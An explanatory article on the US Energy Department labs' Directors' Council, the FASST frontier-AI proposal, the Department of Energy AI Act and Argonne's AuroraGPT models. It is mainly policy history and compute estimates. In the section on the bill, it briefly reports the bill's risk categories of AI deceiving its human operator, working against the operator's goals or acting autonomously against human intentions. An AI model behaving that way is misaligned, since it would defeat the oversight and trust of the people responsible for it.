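# The National Laboratory Directors' Council and the US Energy Department labs' push for frontier AI

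## The directors' council and its 2024 report on US competitiveness

The National Laboratory Directors' Council (NLDC) is the self-governing body of the directors of 17 research laboratories that the US Department of Energy (DOE) funds. From 2019 onward, people at these labs argued that the US government should build its own frontier AI, meaning models near the limit of what anyone can currently build, and use it for science, energy and national security. DOE turned the argument into a programme proposal called FASST in 2023 and 2024, and in November 2025 President Trump created the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led programme of AI for science. The labs are separate institutions with separate operators, but all 17 directors have a vote on the council, so its papers are the first place to look for any common position the labs had on AI.

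### The laboratories and who runs them

The labs grew out of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They now employ about 80,000 people in 13 states, according to the Council on Competitiveness' conference summary *The National Laboratories' 'Horizon Scan'*. Kimberly Budil, director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, said at the conference that the labs take on problems whose payoff may be too distant to attract private investors.

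DOE funds the labs and sets their missions, but outside organisations run all of them except the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the government operates itself. In October 2024 Princeton, Stanford, Iowa State and the University of California each held a lab contract directly. Companies such as UT-Battelle (Oak Ridge) and Triad National Security (Los Alamos) held most of the others. Fermilab, the particle physics lab, has since moved to an operator called Fermi Forward. The Department of Energy's *Description/Specs./Work Statement* for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory requires the University of California to manage the lab and carry out the missions and programmes that DOE assigns.

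Two parts of DOE oversee most of the national labs. The Office of Science, which funds basic research and runs the open-science supercomputers, oversees 10 labs, according to Argonne director Paul Kearns's testimony to the House science committee. They include Argonne, Berkeley, Brookhaven, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, oversees Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. DOE's energy and environmental offices oversee the other four labs, which are Idaho, Savannah River, the National Renewable Energy Laboratory and the National Energy Technology Laboratory.

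### How the council works

The directors set up the council through a memorandum of understanding on 19 October 2007, according to the charter of the National Laboratory Chief Operations Officers, one of the groups that work under the council. In a brief about itself, the National Laboratory Directors' Council (2024) describes itself as "self-organized, self-governing" and says its job is to give the Secretary of Energy and senior DOE managers consensus views on matters that affect the labs.

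The charter of the National Laboratory Directors' Council makes all 17 lab directors members. They elect a four-person executive committee for two-year terms, with one seat for each of DOE's mission areas (science, energy, nuclear security and environment). The council normally decides by consensus. If it holds a vote, each director has one vote and a simple majority decides. A quorum is two thirds of the members, in person or by proxy. Amending the charter requires a two-thirds majority.

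The council's documents differ on how the chair is chosen and how long the chair serves. Under the charter, the executive committee picks one of its incoming members each year to serve one year as vice chair and then one as chair. According to the 2024 brief, the full council elects a chair for two years. The charter is undated, so it is unclear which rule is newer.

The charter calls for at least two meetings a year, but the directors hold four retreats. By 2024, three of these typically included a face-to-face meeting with the Secretary in Washington, up from the two that the National Laboratory Directors' Council (2020) reported in an earlier edition of the brief. In the year before October 2024, the agenda included AI, research security and international competition in science. The brief lists these topics but not what the directors told the Secretary about them, which makes it harder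 to trace the labs' influence on AI policy.

The council also has seats on DOE boards. Its executive committee represents it on the Laboratory Policy Council, and two research officers and two operations officers from the labs sit on the Laboratory Operations Board. DOE had already created the Policy Council and revived the Operations Board when TJ Glauthier (2016), a former deputy energy secretary, wrote to the Secretary about relations with the labs. He considered joint working groups like these the most important steps the Secretary had taken and urged the next administration to keep them.

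Standing working groups, of which there were thirteen in October 2024, do most of the council's routine work. One of them, the National Laboratory Chief Research Officers group, advises both the council and DOE on scientific matters. Its charter tasks it with coordinating strategic planning for new programmes on "grand challenge problems", a description that a multi-lab AI programme would fit well. DOE has also used the group to reach the labs. In August 2021 Frederick Streitz, a DOE science adviser, wanted the labs' input for a federal task force on a National AI Research Resource, and his request went out over the group's mailing list. A recipient, Torre Wenaus (2021), forwarded it to a list at Brookhaven in *input request from Labs for National AI Research Resource Task Force*.

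The other is the federal relations group, whose members share information about legislation and help the council with what the 2024 brief calls "congressional engagement and messaging". Much of this work has been for Lab Days, when directors and exhibits go to Capitol Hill. By 2020 the group had arranged meetings between teams of directors and more than eighty members of Congress or their staff, from 37 states. *DOE Hosts National Lab Day on Capitol Hill* (Henry, 2015) reported that DOE's congressional affairs office organised the Lab Days. By August 2026 the council's website no longer listed the federal relations group among its committees. It is not clear whether the directors dissolved the group or only stopped listing it.

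### What the council cannot do

The council has no evident budget. Its charter makes each member responsible for the cost of attending meetings, and the research and operations officers also cover their own costs. The council has a secretariat and sponsors a leadership course, but neither the charter nor the briefs identify who pays for them.

The council also has no evident authority over the labs. The research officers' charter says their decisions are "not binding on member Laboratories". The operations officers have the same rule, except that DOE can make a decision binding through a contract action. The directors' charter has no such rule, but nothing in it lets a majority of directors commit an unwilling lab to a project. Authority over the labs belongs to DOE, which in August 2026 rewrote the operating directives that govern day-to-day work at its sites. The department's announcement,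 *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), credits "laboratory leaders" with helping in the review but does not name the council.

The Department of Energy's *Reminder on Lobbying Restrictions* (2013) quotes in full a standard clause that bars contractors from spending contract money, "directly or indirectly", to influence congressional action on legislation or appropriations. The clause exempts only communications with members of Congress that federal law already permits. Berkeley's contract, the Department of Energy's *Contract No. DE-AC02-05CH11231*, also restricts lobbying.

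What lab staff may do at public expense is answer questions. Under the Department of Energy's *Lobbying and political activity costs* rule, a contractor can charge DOE for the cost of giving Congress information or expert advice if:

- a member of Congress or a relevant staffer asked for it, in writing or orally, or DOE's contracting officer directed it;
- the advice is factual, technical or scientific;
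- it bears directly on the contract or on proposed legislation;
- the contractor tells the recipient that these are not DOE's views.

Travel costs need more, namely a prior written request that a member of Congress has signed.

A lab director whom a committee invites can explain at length what a government AI programme would make possible, even when a bill is pending, because the rule expressly covers proposed legislation. The same director cannot use contract money to campaign for the bill, though a university or company that runs a lab can still lobby with its own money because the clause covers only contract funds. Expert advice is hard to tell from advocacy when the expert's own institution would receive the funds, but crossing the line can be expensive. The Department of Justice announced in *Sandia Corporation Agrees to Pay $4.7 Million to Resolve Allegations* (2015) that the Lockheed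 Martin subsidiary then running Sandia would pay $4,790,042 over allegations that it had used federal funds to lobby for the renewal of its own contract.

### The July 2024 report

The National Laboratory Directors' Council's main public statement in these years is *Ensuring U.S. Leadership in a Competitive Future* (2024), which the research officers helped to prepare. According to Berkeley Lab, the report is also known as the "2024 Horizon Scan". An earlier report, from 2020, covered future opportunities in science and technology.

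The directors begin by saying that the United States produced 20 times as many high-impact scientific papers as China in 2003, but that China had caught up by 2022 and has since moved ahead. The rest of their argument covers five areas: accelerating discovery and technology, future energy systems, national security, research facilities, and the scientific workforce.

In the first area, the directors list AI as one of seven technologies in which they think the country has to innovate to stay competitive. The other six are energy-efficient computing beyond the exascale (an exascale machine does at least a billion billion calculations per second), microelectronics, quantum information science, networked "scientific laboratories of the future", fusion, and the large-scale study of genes and metabolism. In the AI entry, which is about a hundred words long, the directors mention ChatGPT and suggest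 that generative AI could help with DOE's work in science, climate, energy and security. They assert that DOE can develop "trustworthy, secure, and energy-efficient AI systems" because of the labs' supercomputers, their large scientific and classified datasets, and their long-standing partnerships with industry.

The directors mention AI in many other places, mostly as a tool. They expect it to run a largely autonomous power grid, help search for a workable fusion design, and become part of "every aspect" of how research facilities operate. They also say it adds to energy demand, and cite large language models as one reason the country needs more efficient computers.

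A closing section titled "Why Us?" makes the general case for DOE. The directors argue that the labs have practised big-team science for nearly 80 years and have an unequalled workforce. The labs work to negotiated deliverables, and they control access to their sites, which helps them collaborate with foreigners without giving technology away. Earlier in the report, the directors say that DOE is the only federal research agency with formal membership in the US intelligence community.

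These are decent arguments for having national laboratories, but they are incomplete as arguments for a government frontier model because the directors never compare the labs with the companies that were already building such models. Classified data is almost the only reason they give for DOE to train a large model when OpenAI or Google could do it.

The directors' requests are also general. They want "a renewed commitment and a future-focused strategy", money for buildings and utilities, a long-range plan for new and upgraded research facilities, demonstration projects for energy technology, more partnerships, and continued recruitment from abroad. They don't estimate what any of this would cost. The report's dollar figures concern other things, such as more than $2.5 trillion in damage from severe weather.

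The directors do not mention FASST in the report, though they very likely knew about it. DOE unveiled its FASST roadmap on 16 July 2024, the same month as the report, and MeriTalk reported that the department had announced the initiative earlier that year, with all 17 labs taking part. The directors cite a magazine article from 12 June 2024, so they were still revising the text in the weeks before the roadmap came out. The reason for the omission is not clear from the public documents. The lobbying rules may have made the directors wary of endorsing a programme that needed money from Congress. Or they may have left out a single programme because they needed consensus among 17 labs, some of which care much more about fusion or accelerators than about language models.

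The report contains very little on AI risk. The directors use the words "trustworthy" and "secure", and list AI among the fast-moving technologies that could help hostile actors. They also note concerns that AI design tools for drugs and biomaterials could be used for harm, followed by a single sentence on the need for "AI safety and security approaches". They do not discuss AI systems escaping human control or propose that the labs test companies' models for dangerous capabilities.

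Five directors presented the report at the Council on Competitiveness session. AI comes up once in the published summary, in a list of fields that Oak Ridge's director, Stephen Streiffer, gave to show that the labs work on more than energy. Research security and the difficulty of working with industry at "the speed of government" got far more attention.

### Other statements in the council's name

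Only one other public statement on AI appears to have been made in the council's name between 2023 and 2026. In the Department of Energy's press release of 24 November 2025, *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation*, Idaho National Laboratory director John Wagner, speaking as the council's chair, welcomed the mission for giving lab scientists "tools to work at the speed of innovation". Wagner was endorsing a decision the president had already made by signing the order. The release does not indicate whether the directors had voted to support it.

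The working groups did somewhat more. According to the 2024 brief, the labs' communications officers had spent part of the previous year publicising the lab system's AI work, and the operations officers were looking for ways to use AI in running the labs. Neither activity was a proposal for the government to build a frontier model.

Only a small part of the public advocacy came from the council itself, in a short entry in a report about many technologies and one supportive quotation. The directors may well have pressed the case harder in their private meetings with the Secretary, but individual labs, their staff and DOE made the detailed public argument. Berkeley Lab, for example, describes the labs' main AI report as the product of workshops that "the national laboratories" organised, and does not mention the council.

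Labs have continued to cooperate on AI outside the council. In August 2025, six national labs met with a nuclear weapons plant and a Johns Hopkins research centre to align their AI standards, and planned joint recommendations for DOE's leadership, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *National labs launch AI collaboration at Idaho roundtable* (2025). Two Idaho staff members organised the meeting. FedScoop reported that Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary in charge of the Genesis Mission, has met all 17 lab directors every week since the mission began. The same 17 directors make up the council, but in these meetings they report to Gil on the progress of DOE's programme.

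## The FASST proposal for a government frontier AI programme, 2019 to 2024

FASST, or Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology, began as the labs' search for a project to follow exascale computing. Town hall meetings in 2007 had led to DOE's programme to build exascale supercomputers, and the labs held town halls again in 2019. In *AI for Science Town Halls*, Nichols (2019) told a DOE advisory committee that the labs wanted ideas for "the next big thing".

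### From the town halls to the six-lab report

More than 1,000 scientists and engineers attended four town halls that Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley hosted between July and October 2019. The co-chairs were three associate laboratory directors, Rick Stevens of Argonne, Jeff Nichols of Oak Ridge and Katherine Yelick of Berkeley. They published the results in 2020 as Argonne's *AI for Science*. They wanted AI to speed up simulations, control instruments and run "self-driving" laboratories, in which robots carry out experiments chosen by an AI system. Some of these jobs had no commercial equivalent. According to Argonne, some DOE instruments need a response in about 100 nanoseconds, while a self-driving car needs one within milliseconds.

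A subcommittee of DOE's Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee turned this into a request for a programme. Its *Final Draft of Report to the Committee* (2020) recommended a ten-year initiative with funding on the scale of the exascale effort. The subcommittee also found that commercial tools were not good enough for DOE's needs, because scientific data are often sparse, unlabelled and expensive to collect, and scientists need to know how uncertain a result is. This finding applied to the products of 2020 and did not rule out companies building better ones later.

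The labs held a second round of workshops in 2022, and ChatGPT came out while they were writing up the results. They published them as Argonne National Laboratory's *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (2023). The programme committee had one member each from Argonne, Berkeley, Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Sandia. All six were associate directors or programme managers, so none of them sat on the directors' council. They organised the report around six uses of AI:

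- surrogate models, which are fast approximations that learn from the output of slower simulations;
- foundation models, which train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, here for finding and combining scientific knowledge;
- predicting the properties of a material, or working backwards from the properties to a design;
- designing, predicting and controlling complex systems such as reactors and power grids;
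- autonomous discovery with robots;
- programming and software engineering.

Only foundation models clearly needed anything like a frontier training run. A lab can build a surrogate model of plasma turbulence with far less computing. Much of the report therefore supports a large AI research programme, but not a government rival to GPT-4. The labs knew foundation models would be the hard part and wrote that building them would take a "moonshot" level of effort, according to *DOE labs pitch major AI R&D initiative to Congress* (Taylor, 2023).

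DOE had no official position in August 2023, though its staff were already using the report in congressional briefings. At one briefing, organised by Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer for the whole Senate, Stevens said the initiative could be "several times or more" the scale of the $1.8 billion Exascale Computing Project. Under new budget caps, however, both chambers had proposed cutting DOE's main computing research programme by 5%, to just over $1 billion. Taylor reported that Stevens hoped for a special appropriation instead.

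### Stevens's case to the Senate

Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk told a Senate energy committee hearing on 7 September 2023 that DOE was proposing FASST and had drawn partly on the six-lab report, according to *Manchin Seeks to Expand DOE Role in AI Research* (Taylor, 2023). Stevens also testified and gave the fullest public argument for the programme. He was not a member of the council, where Argonne's director, Paul Kearns, held the lab's seat.

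Stevens (2023), in *Testimony of Rick Stevens*, began with the objection that DOE could just use GPT-4. He thought researchers should use commercial systems as much as possible when they were the best tool and the work was not sensitive, but he gave three reasons for DOE to go further.

The first was specialized data. Stevens said DOE had thousands of times more scientific data than the largest AI models had trained on, and that commercial systems would "never be deeply trained" on it. The comparison somewhat overstates DOE's advantage, because raw instrument readings are not ready to use as training data. The next year, Stevens planned to use about 67 times as much training data as he attributed to GPT-4, and he expected preparing it to take years.

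He also argued that scientists analysing data, or operators running a life-critical system, can trust a model only if they know its training data and can check its outputs at scale. Commercial models are weak in this respect, but a government could also address that by making disclosure a condition of its contracts.

The third reason was security, since DOE needed powerful models inside secure computing facilities for classified work and for studying the dangers of other developers' models. In *Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk* (2023), Turk likewise said the country would need to develop "unique classified AI models". Security is a strong reason to run a model on government computers but a weaker reason for the government to train one from scratch, because a company can install a finished model on a classified machine.

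Stevens wanted a project "of similar scale and investment as the Manhattan Project". He noted that leading AI groups had about 1,000 researchers and developers working on a small number of models, yet produced a major system only about once or twice a year. Turk also referred to the Manhattan Project, but made the milder point that DOE was "not starting from zero" because Congress had already paid for the computers and the workforce.

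Turk's own case for government involvement was mostly about risk. Companies do not see much of the relevant intelligence, they invest according to what their customers want, and they face state-backed competitors. These are good reasons for the government to work closely with industry, but they don't settle whether it should train its own frontier models.

Committee chair Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, also raised the risk of duplication at the hearing, which he treated as a reason to choose DOE. In Rev's transcript, *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*, he says the country should build on existing programmes such as exascale to avoid wasting money. His argument addresses the concern that other agencies would start similar programmes, but not the concern that DOE would duplicate the work of companies.

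John Barrasso, the committee's senior Republican, asked whether the benefit of having Chinese nationals at the labs outweighed the risk of espionage. According to Taylor, Turk replied that DOE had a "risk matrix" with extra restrictions for six sensitive technologies, including AI, and that foreign-born scientists had long been important to American research. Barrasso supported DOE's work on AI in general, but his question would matter more as the labs' models and data became more valuable, and it came up again when the committee rewrote Manchin's bill.

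### The plan in numbers

DOE formally announced FASST in May 2024. Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024) reported that the programme would also cover new computer designs, AI's energy demand and "trustworthy and secure AI". Later that month Stevens gave the advisory committee what he called a "sketch of a plan". His slides, *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, are much more specific than anything DOE published.

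Stevens proposed to assemble 1,000 trillion tokens, the units in which developers count training data, over five years. He estimated that GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 were each trained on about 15 trillion. He divided the total among fifteen fields, with 100 trillion each from accelerators, cosmology, fusion, manufacturing and reactors, and only 3 trillion from computer science. He warned that a delay in the data would delay everything else.

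The data would go into an open-science foundation model and a separate one for national security, along with models for particular fields. He gave eleven examples, from particle physics to carbon management. Staff would then adapt these models for hundreds or thousands of DOE tasks. He wanted about ten frontier models a year and 2,000 more staff, with the following schedule:

| Fiscal year | AI hubs | Field-specific models | Applications | AI exaflops | Active users |
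|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 2027 | 9 | 6 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2028 | 12 | 8 | 30 | 200 | 5,000 |
| 2029 | 12 | 10 | 40 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 2030 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

Exascale computers are rated in exaflops, but AI exaflops count calculations at lower numerical precision. Computers can do these calculations faster, so AI exaflops are not comparable with the usual supercomputer ratings. Stevens treated 200 AI exaflops as ten times what DOE's exascale machines could then provide.

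One of his slides has the note "10 EF for 100 days" beside the threshold of 10^26 operations, above which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report a model to the government. Ten exaflops is 10^19 operations per second, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run comes to about 8.6 × 10^25 operations, or 86% of the threshold. The true figure would be lower, because real training runs fall short of a machine's peak speed.

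Stevens used the common rule that training takes about six operations per token for each parameter, the adjustable numbers inside a model. By that rule, 8.6 × 10^25 operations is enough to train a model with a little under one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Ten such runs a year would use about 27 AI exaflops continuously, so the 200 AI exaflops that Stevens wanted for training left a lot of room for inefficiency, failed runs and larger models.

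He told the committee that building the models could "completely consume" both of the Office of Science's exascale computers, according to FYI's *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024). This was partly an argument for buying new machines, since the existing ones already had scientific users. He also expected DOE to eventually serve about 200,000 researchers a day, ten times the number of active users in his schedule for 2030.

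Stevens did not give a cost for FASST, saying only that it would "fit" within the $32 billion a year that Schumer's group of senators had just proposed for non-defence AI. FYI reported that DOE requested $455 million for AI in fiscal year 2025.

### Whether companies would do the work

"The private sector is not going to do the lifting for science," Stevens told the advisory committee. He said the labs had talked to companies, which were interested but could not afford it. This claim was much stronger than the subcommittee's finding in 2020, and it is hard to check because he did not name the companies or describe what he had asked them to do. The leading companies were already paying for frontier training runs, so they probably had the money but expected too little return from scientific data.

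Stevens's own slides include a counterexample in MatterGen, a Microsoft model that designs new materials, which he showed among his examples of foundation models for science. He also showed MACE-MP0, a chemistry model whose developers trained it on an existing database, the Materials Project. Neither is close to a model of all DOE's data, but they suggest that companies will build scientific models where they see a market, and that publishing good data can be enough to get others to build them.

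The claim is most convincing for nuclear weapons data, which companies cannot freely use, and for fields like particle physics that have few paying customers. It is weakest for materials and biology. As a middle course, DOE could have prepared the data and paid companies to do the training. Stevens wanted partnerships with industry, but neither his testimony nor his slides compare the cost of this option with the cost of DOE training the models itself.

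### The roadmap, and whether DOE should also regulate

The U.S. Department of Energy followed with a roadmap in July 2024, saying in *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that it and the labs aimed to build "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems". The roadmap had four parts: data ready for AI training, frontier-scale computing, safe and trustworthy models, and applications.

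In the autumn DOE asked the public how it should carry out the roadmap with its "existing assets" (quoted in Lockwood, 2024, *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt*). The programme had no dedicated money yet, and Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, wrote in his notes on it that he did not know the schedule "because it is not funded". He was also unsure what "AI-ready" data meant, and he found AI governance the most compelling of the promised outcomes.

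DOE and the labs never fully resolved what role DOE should play in governing AI. At the Senate-wide briefing in 2023, Stevens said DOE was "probably not the right organization" to lead on monitoring and regulation. In his testimony two months later, he gave it a supporting role. As a "trusted neutral party", DOE would develop methods that regulators could use to assess the risks of other developers' models.

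This is a sensible division of labour, and staff who build large models are likely to be better at testing them. But DOE would be less neutral once it had its own frontier models to promote. Turk had praised the Atomic Energy Commission, DOE's predecessor, for its dual mission. Congress abolished that commission in 1974, largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The question remained after FASST. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* reported on a later bipartisan bill that would have put a programme for evaluating advanced AI systems at DOE.

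### The Department of Energy AI Act

On 10 July 2024, six days before the roadmap came out, Manchin and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, introduced a bill to authorize FASST. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), or S. 4664, would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, which is probably why Utility Dive called FASST a $12 billion initiative. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately.

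The hardware companies AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron backed a "FASST Act" in a letter included in the record of a separate U.S. Senate hearing, at which Manchin also spoke. All five had an interest in the sale of computers or chips, so the letter is better evidence that the programme would buy a lot of hardware than that it was a good idea.

The bill would have given DOE three years to develop "best-in-class" foundation models for open science and national security. It defined frontier AI to include any model with more than a trillion parameters, about the size in Stevens's example. It also required DOE's strategic plan to be consistent with the six-lab report of 2023. This would have given some legal force to a document by lab staff, though the directors' council had never publicly endorsed it.

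The bill would have required DOE to classify at least seven kinds of risk, including help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and malware. Two concerned loss of control: AI that could deceive a human operator or work against the operator's goals, and AI that could act autonomously "in ways that conflict with human intentions". The bill also called for research on alignment, which it defined as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions.

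The Senate energy committee approved the bill on 19 November, according to FYI's *Department of Energy AI Act*, and Manchin reported it to the full Senate two days later with a replacement text. The main differences between the U.S. Senate's reported version and the original are:

| | Introduced, July 2024 | Reported, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Money for FASST | $2.4 billion a year for five years | No amount |
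| AI centres at the labs | At least 8, with at least $30 million a year each | At least 8, with no minimum funding; at least one for applied energy where practicable |
| Workforce | At least 500 new researchers; 10% of funds for education and training | At least 500 new researchers; no share of funds |
| AI risks to classify | Seven | Nine |
| Foreign visitors to the labs | No separate section | Counterintelligence reviews and quarterly reports to Congress |

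The rewrite kept both loss-of-control risks and added two categories, one for the risk of hackers compromising an AI system's data and a general one for emerging or unforeseen risks. It also put more emphasis on security throughout. For example, DOE was to restrict and secure datasets as well as distribute them.

The new section on foreign visitors addressed Barrasso's concern. According to the section, the labs gave about 40,000 foreign citizens access to their sites, information or technology in fiscal year 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia. DOE's counterintelligence office would have set a policy for assessing certain visitors and advised the labs about risky ones, but the section would not have banned foreign visitors. Congress would have learned how often a lab went against the advice. The section authorized "such sums as may be necessary" and was the only part of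 the reported bill that still authorized money.

It is unclear why the $2.4 billion was removed from the bill. The committee did not publish a written report with it, according to FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act*. Congress could still have funded FASST without a figure in the bill, but supporters lost their best evidence that senators were willing to spend on the scale Stevens had in mind. Brandon Williams, a New York Republican, sponsored a counterpart in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would have provided $300 million a year, an eighth of the original Senate figure, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*. Both bills expired without passing when the Congress ended in January 2025.

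### Other witnesses from the labs and DOE

Other lab witnesses in these years also ranked below the directors. Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge testified at the Senate hearing whose record contains the hardware companies' letter. Georgia Tourassi, Oak Ridge's associate director for computing, testified to two House subcommittees in February 2024 (Tourassi, 2024, *Testimony of Dr. Georgia Tourassi*). That June, Jennifer Gaudioso, who ran Sandia's computing research centre, testified to the Joint Economic Committee. She used Sandia to illustrate what the national labs could do (Gaudioso, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*). Her main theme was data, and she said the scientists who produce it know how to interpret it and make it "AI-ready" (Sandia Lab News, 2024).

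DOE also sent its own officials. *Testimony of Helena Fu* (Fu, 2023) presented the department's vision to a House committee in December 2023, with an opening almost identical to Turk's.

Four council members testified together on 12 February 2025, after the bills had died: John Wagner of Idaho, Thom Mason of Los Alamos, Paul Kearns of Argonne and Kimberly Budil of Livermore. The hearing was about the labs in general, and the House Science Committee (2025) listed AI as one topic alongside hostile threats, construction projects and quantum technology. In *Testimony before the Energy Subcommittee*, Budil (2025) called the labs "unrivaled strategic assets" but said she was speaking on behalf of Livermore. Mason (2025), in *Testimony of Dr. Thomas Mason*, and Kearns likewise introduced themselves as directors of their own labs. The Biden administration had already left office, and the Genesis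 Mission replaced FASST later that year.

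## The labs' own models and their work with AI companies

Congress never passed the FASST bills, so the labs had to rely on their existing exascale computers, internal research budgets and growing access to company models. Their work from 2023 to 2025 is a rough test of Stevens's claim that companies would not build what science needed, though not an entirely fair one, because the labs had far less staff and computing power than he had asked for.

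### AuroraGPT

Argonne National Laboratory began AuroraGPT, a series of language models for science, in March 2024, according to its *Project Overview*. The name comes from Aurora, the lab's exascale computer. Stevens leads the project, which has eight working groups with tasks ranging from data preparation to safety evaluation. *AuroraGPT*, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's summary of the project's award of computer time, calls the project a "pilot project" for the kind of general-purpose scientific models that FASST envisioned.

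According to Thakur's *AuroraGPT* (2025), Argonne paid for the project from its laboratory-directed research funds, the part of a lab's budget that it can spend on projects it chooses. The long-term goal was a large model that could reason about several kinds of scientific data and produce new insights.

The team planned models of 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more. Some press coverage went further, and Afifi-Sabet, in *The GPT to rule them all*, reported that training of a one-trillion-parameter model had begun. The general-purpose models that Argonne has described since then are far smaller. Foreman (2025), in *AuroraGPT*, reported two:

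- AuroraGPT-7B, with about 7 billion parameters, which the team trained on 2 trillion tokens using 64 of Aurora's more than 10,000 nodes;
- AuroraGPT-2B, with about 2 billion parameters, which the team trained on 7 trillion tokens in runs on 256 and 520 nodes.

Each model needed about 8.4 × 10^22 training operations, by the rule of six operations per parameter for each token. That is roughly a thousandth of the operations in the 100-day run on Stevens's FASST slide.

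Aurora could probably have supported much more. Foreman lists many practical problems, including new hardware, poor software support for it, and a file system that slowed down when other people were using it. But Intel researchers got further on the same machine. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes how they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens. It scored 47.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives about 25%, while a similar open model from the Allen Institute for AI scored 50.5%. They also started training a 220-billion-parameter model and kept about 90% efficiency as they scaled up to roughly a tenth of the machine. They stopped that model at 100 billion tokens because they only wanted to show that the method scaled. These results suggest that AuroraGPT was short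 of money, staff and machine time more than of a suitable computer.

AuroraGPT has done very little to settle Stevens's main argument, which was about data. Thakur's partial inventory of the training material lists mostly public web text, code and scientific papers. The only item he labels as DOE's own is 9 gigabytes of code, compared with 5 terabytes for Dolma, a public text collection. Foreman also said the plan was to train on publicly available data, although the team hoped to gather more than 20 trillion tokens of scientific text and structured data.

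A language model learns from text, so someone first has to turn each instrument reading or database record into a written "narrative". Thakur said that simple templates produce so much repetition that a model memorises it. The team therefore had other language models write the narratives, and found that the models tend to skip fields unless the prompt tells them not to. One of the project's stated aims was to measure how much papers and structured data add to ordinary web text. That measurement doesn't appear to be public, though it would be the most useful result the project could publish for the FASST debate.

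### What the Argonne team measured

The team did publish a good deal on evaluation, mostly of other developers' models. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) combined multiple-choice questions, open-ended problems, close study of a model working on one research problem, and analysis of many scientists' conversations with a model.

In one detailed study, the researchers asked models to reproduce the central idea of a prize-winning 2024 computing paper. GPT-4o needed five prompts, and OpenAI's later o1-preview needed one. Each comparison took two researchers five to six hours, and a single problem is little evidence of how models would perform in science generally.

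On 1 November 2024, Argonne staff tested o1-preview on their own problems and recorded 180 conversations. In a survey afterwards, 59% said such models noticeably or significantly improved their productivity, and 51% compared them to PhD students or postdocs. Only 21% thought the solutions were notably novel. The survey recorded volunteers' opinions after one session and had no comparison group, and Cappello and colleagues warned against treating the results as definitive. They also had Meta's Llama 3.3 review 125 of the transcripts. It rated o1-preview's knowledge highly but found weaknesses in experimental design and in judging evidence. The researchers said this review still needed human checking.

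No published score appears to compare AuroraGPT with a leading company model on scientific work. In *Automated MCQA Benchmarking at Scale* (2025), Argonne researchers generated more than 16,000 questions from 22,000 papers and abstracts on radiation and cancer biology. Small models answered them better when they could look up a larger model's stored reasoning than when they could look up the source documents. This result points to a cheaper way of getting a useful small model.

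Argonne did better with a specialised model. Foreman reported that AERIS, a weather model with up to 80 billion parameters, beat the European weather centre's ensemble forecasts at medium range and was competitive with Google DeepMind's GenCast. The team ran its training software on almost all of Aurora. This is decent evidence that a lab can match a leading company in a particular scientific field. But AERIS was trained on ERA5, a public European record of past weather, so the lab's advantage was its computer and staff rather than exclusive data.

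By May 2026 AuroraGPT was one option in Argonne's inference service, which runs models on the lab's own machines. An announcement on Business Wire listed it beside open models from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Researchers at eight other national labs could use the service, according to Nextgov's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026). MeriTalk reported that Argonne justified the service by saying companies can change their hosted models without notice, which makes research hard to reproduce. A lab can solve that problem, though, by keeping a copy of a company's open model.

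It is hard to tell how many people chose AuroraGPT. Thakur said in September 2025 that the service had handled 8.7 million requests, but he did not break that total down by model, and the service had roughly 30. On a public download site, one version from Argonne National Laboratory had 26 downloads in a month in early 2025. That figure understates the model's use because lab staff could use it without downloading it.

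DOE has since chosen a different arrangement for its next open science model, Genesis-Science-1. Under the plan in Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company obtains the computing power and trains the model, while the labs supply data, tasks and evaluations. This is close to the middle option, whose cost Stevens never estimated.

### The Trillion Parameter Consortium

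The labs also tried to share the work internationally. The Trillion Parameter Consortium, launched in November 2023, brings together people who build large scientific models and people who run large computers. At launch, its online workspace had more than 500 participants from nearly 70 organisations, according to the SCI Institute's *TPC Announced with Founding Partners*, but the consortium had not yet worked out its governance or membership rules.

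By October 2024 the Trillion Parameter Consortium had more than 80 member organisations, including 14 of the 17 national labs, universities and supercomputing centres abroad, and companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel. Its goals were to build an open community and help members find collaborators, according to BigDATAwire's *The Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC) Has Cleared the Tower* (2025). It has held seminars, hackathons and conferences, and AIwire counted over 130 participants on the first day of its July 2025 meeting. It scheduled its next conference for mid-2026 in Baltimore.

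The consortium is better understood as a professional network than as an alternative to FASST. Despite its name, it does not appear to have trained a trillion-parameter model. It has no evident computing budget of its own, and its members include competing firms.

### Company models at the labs

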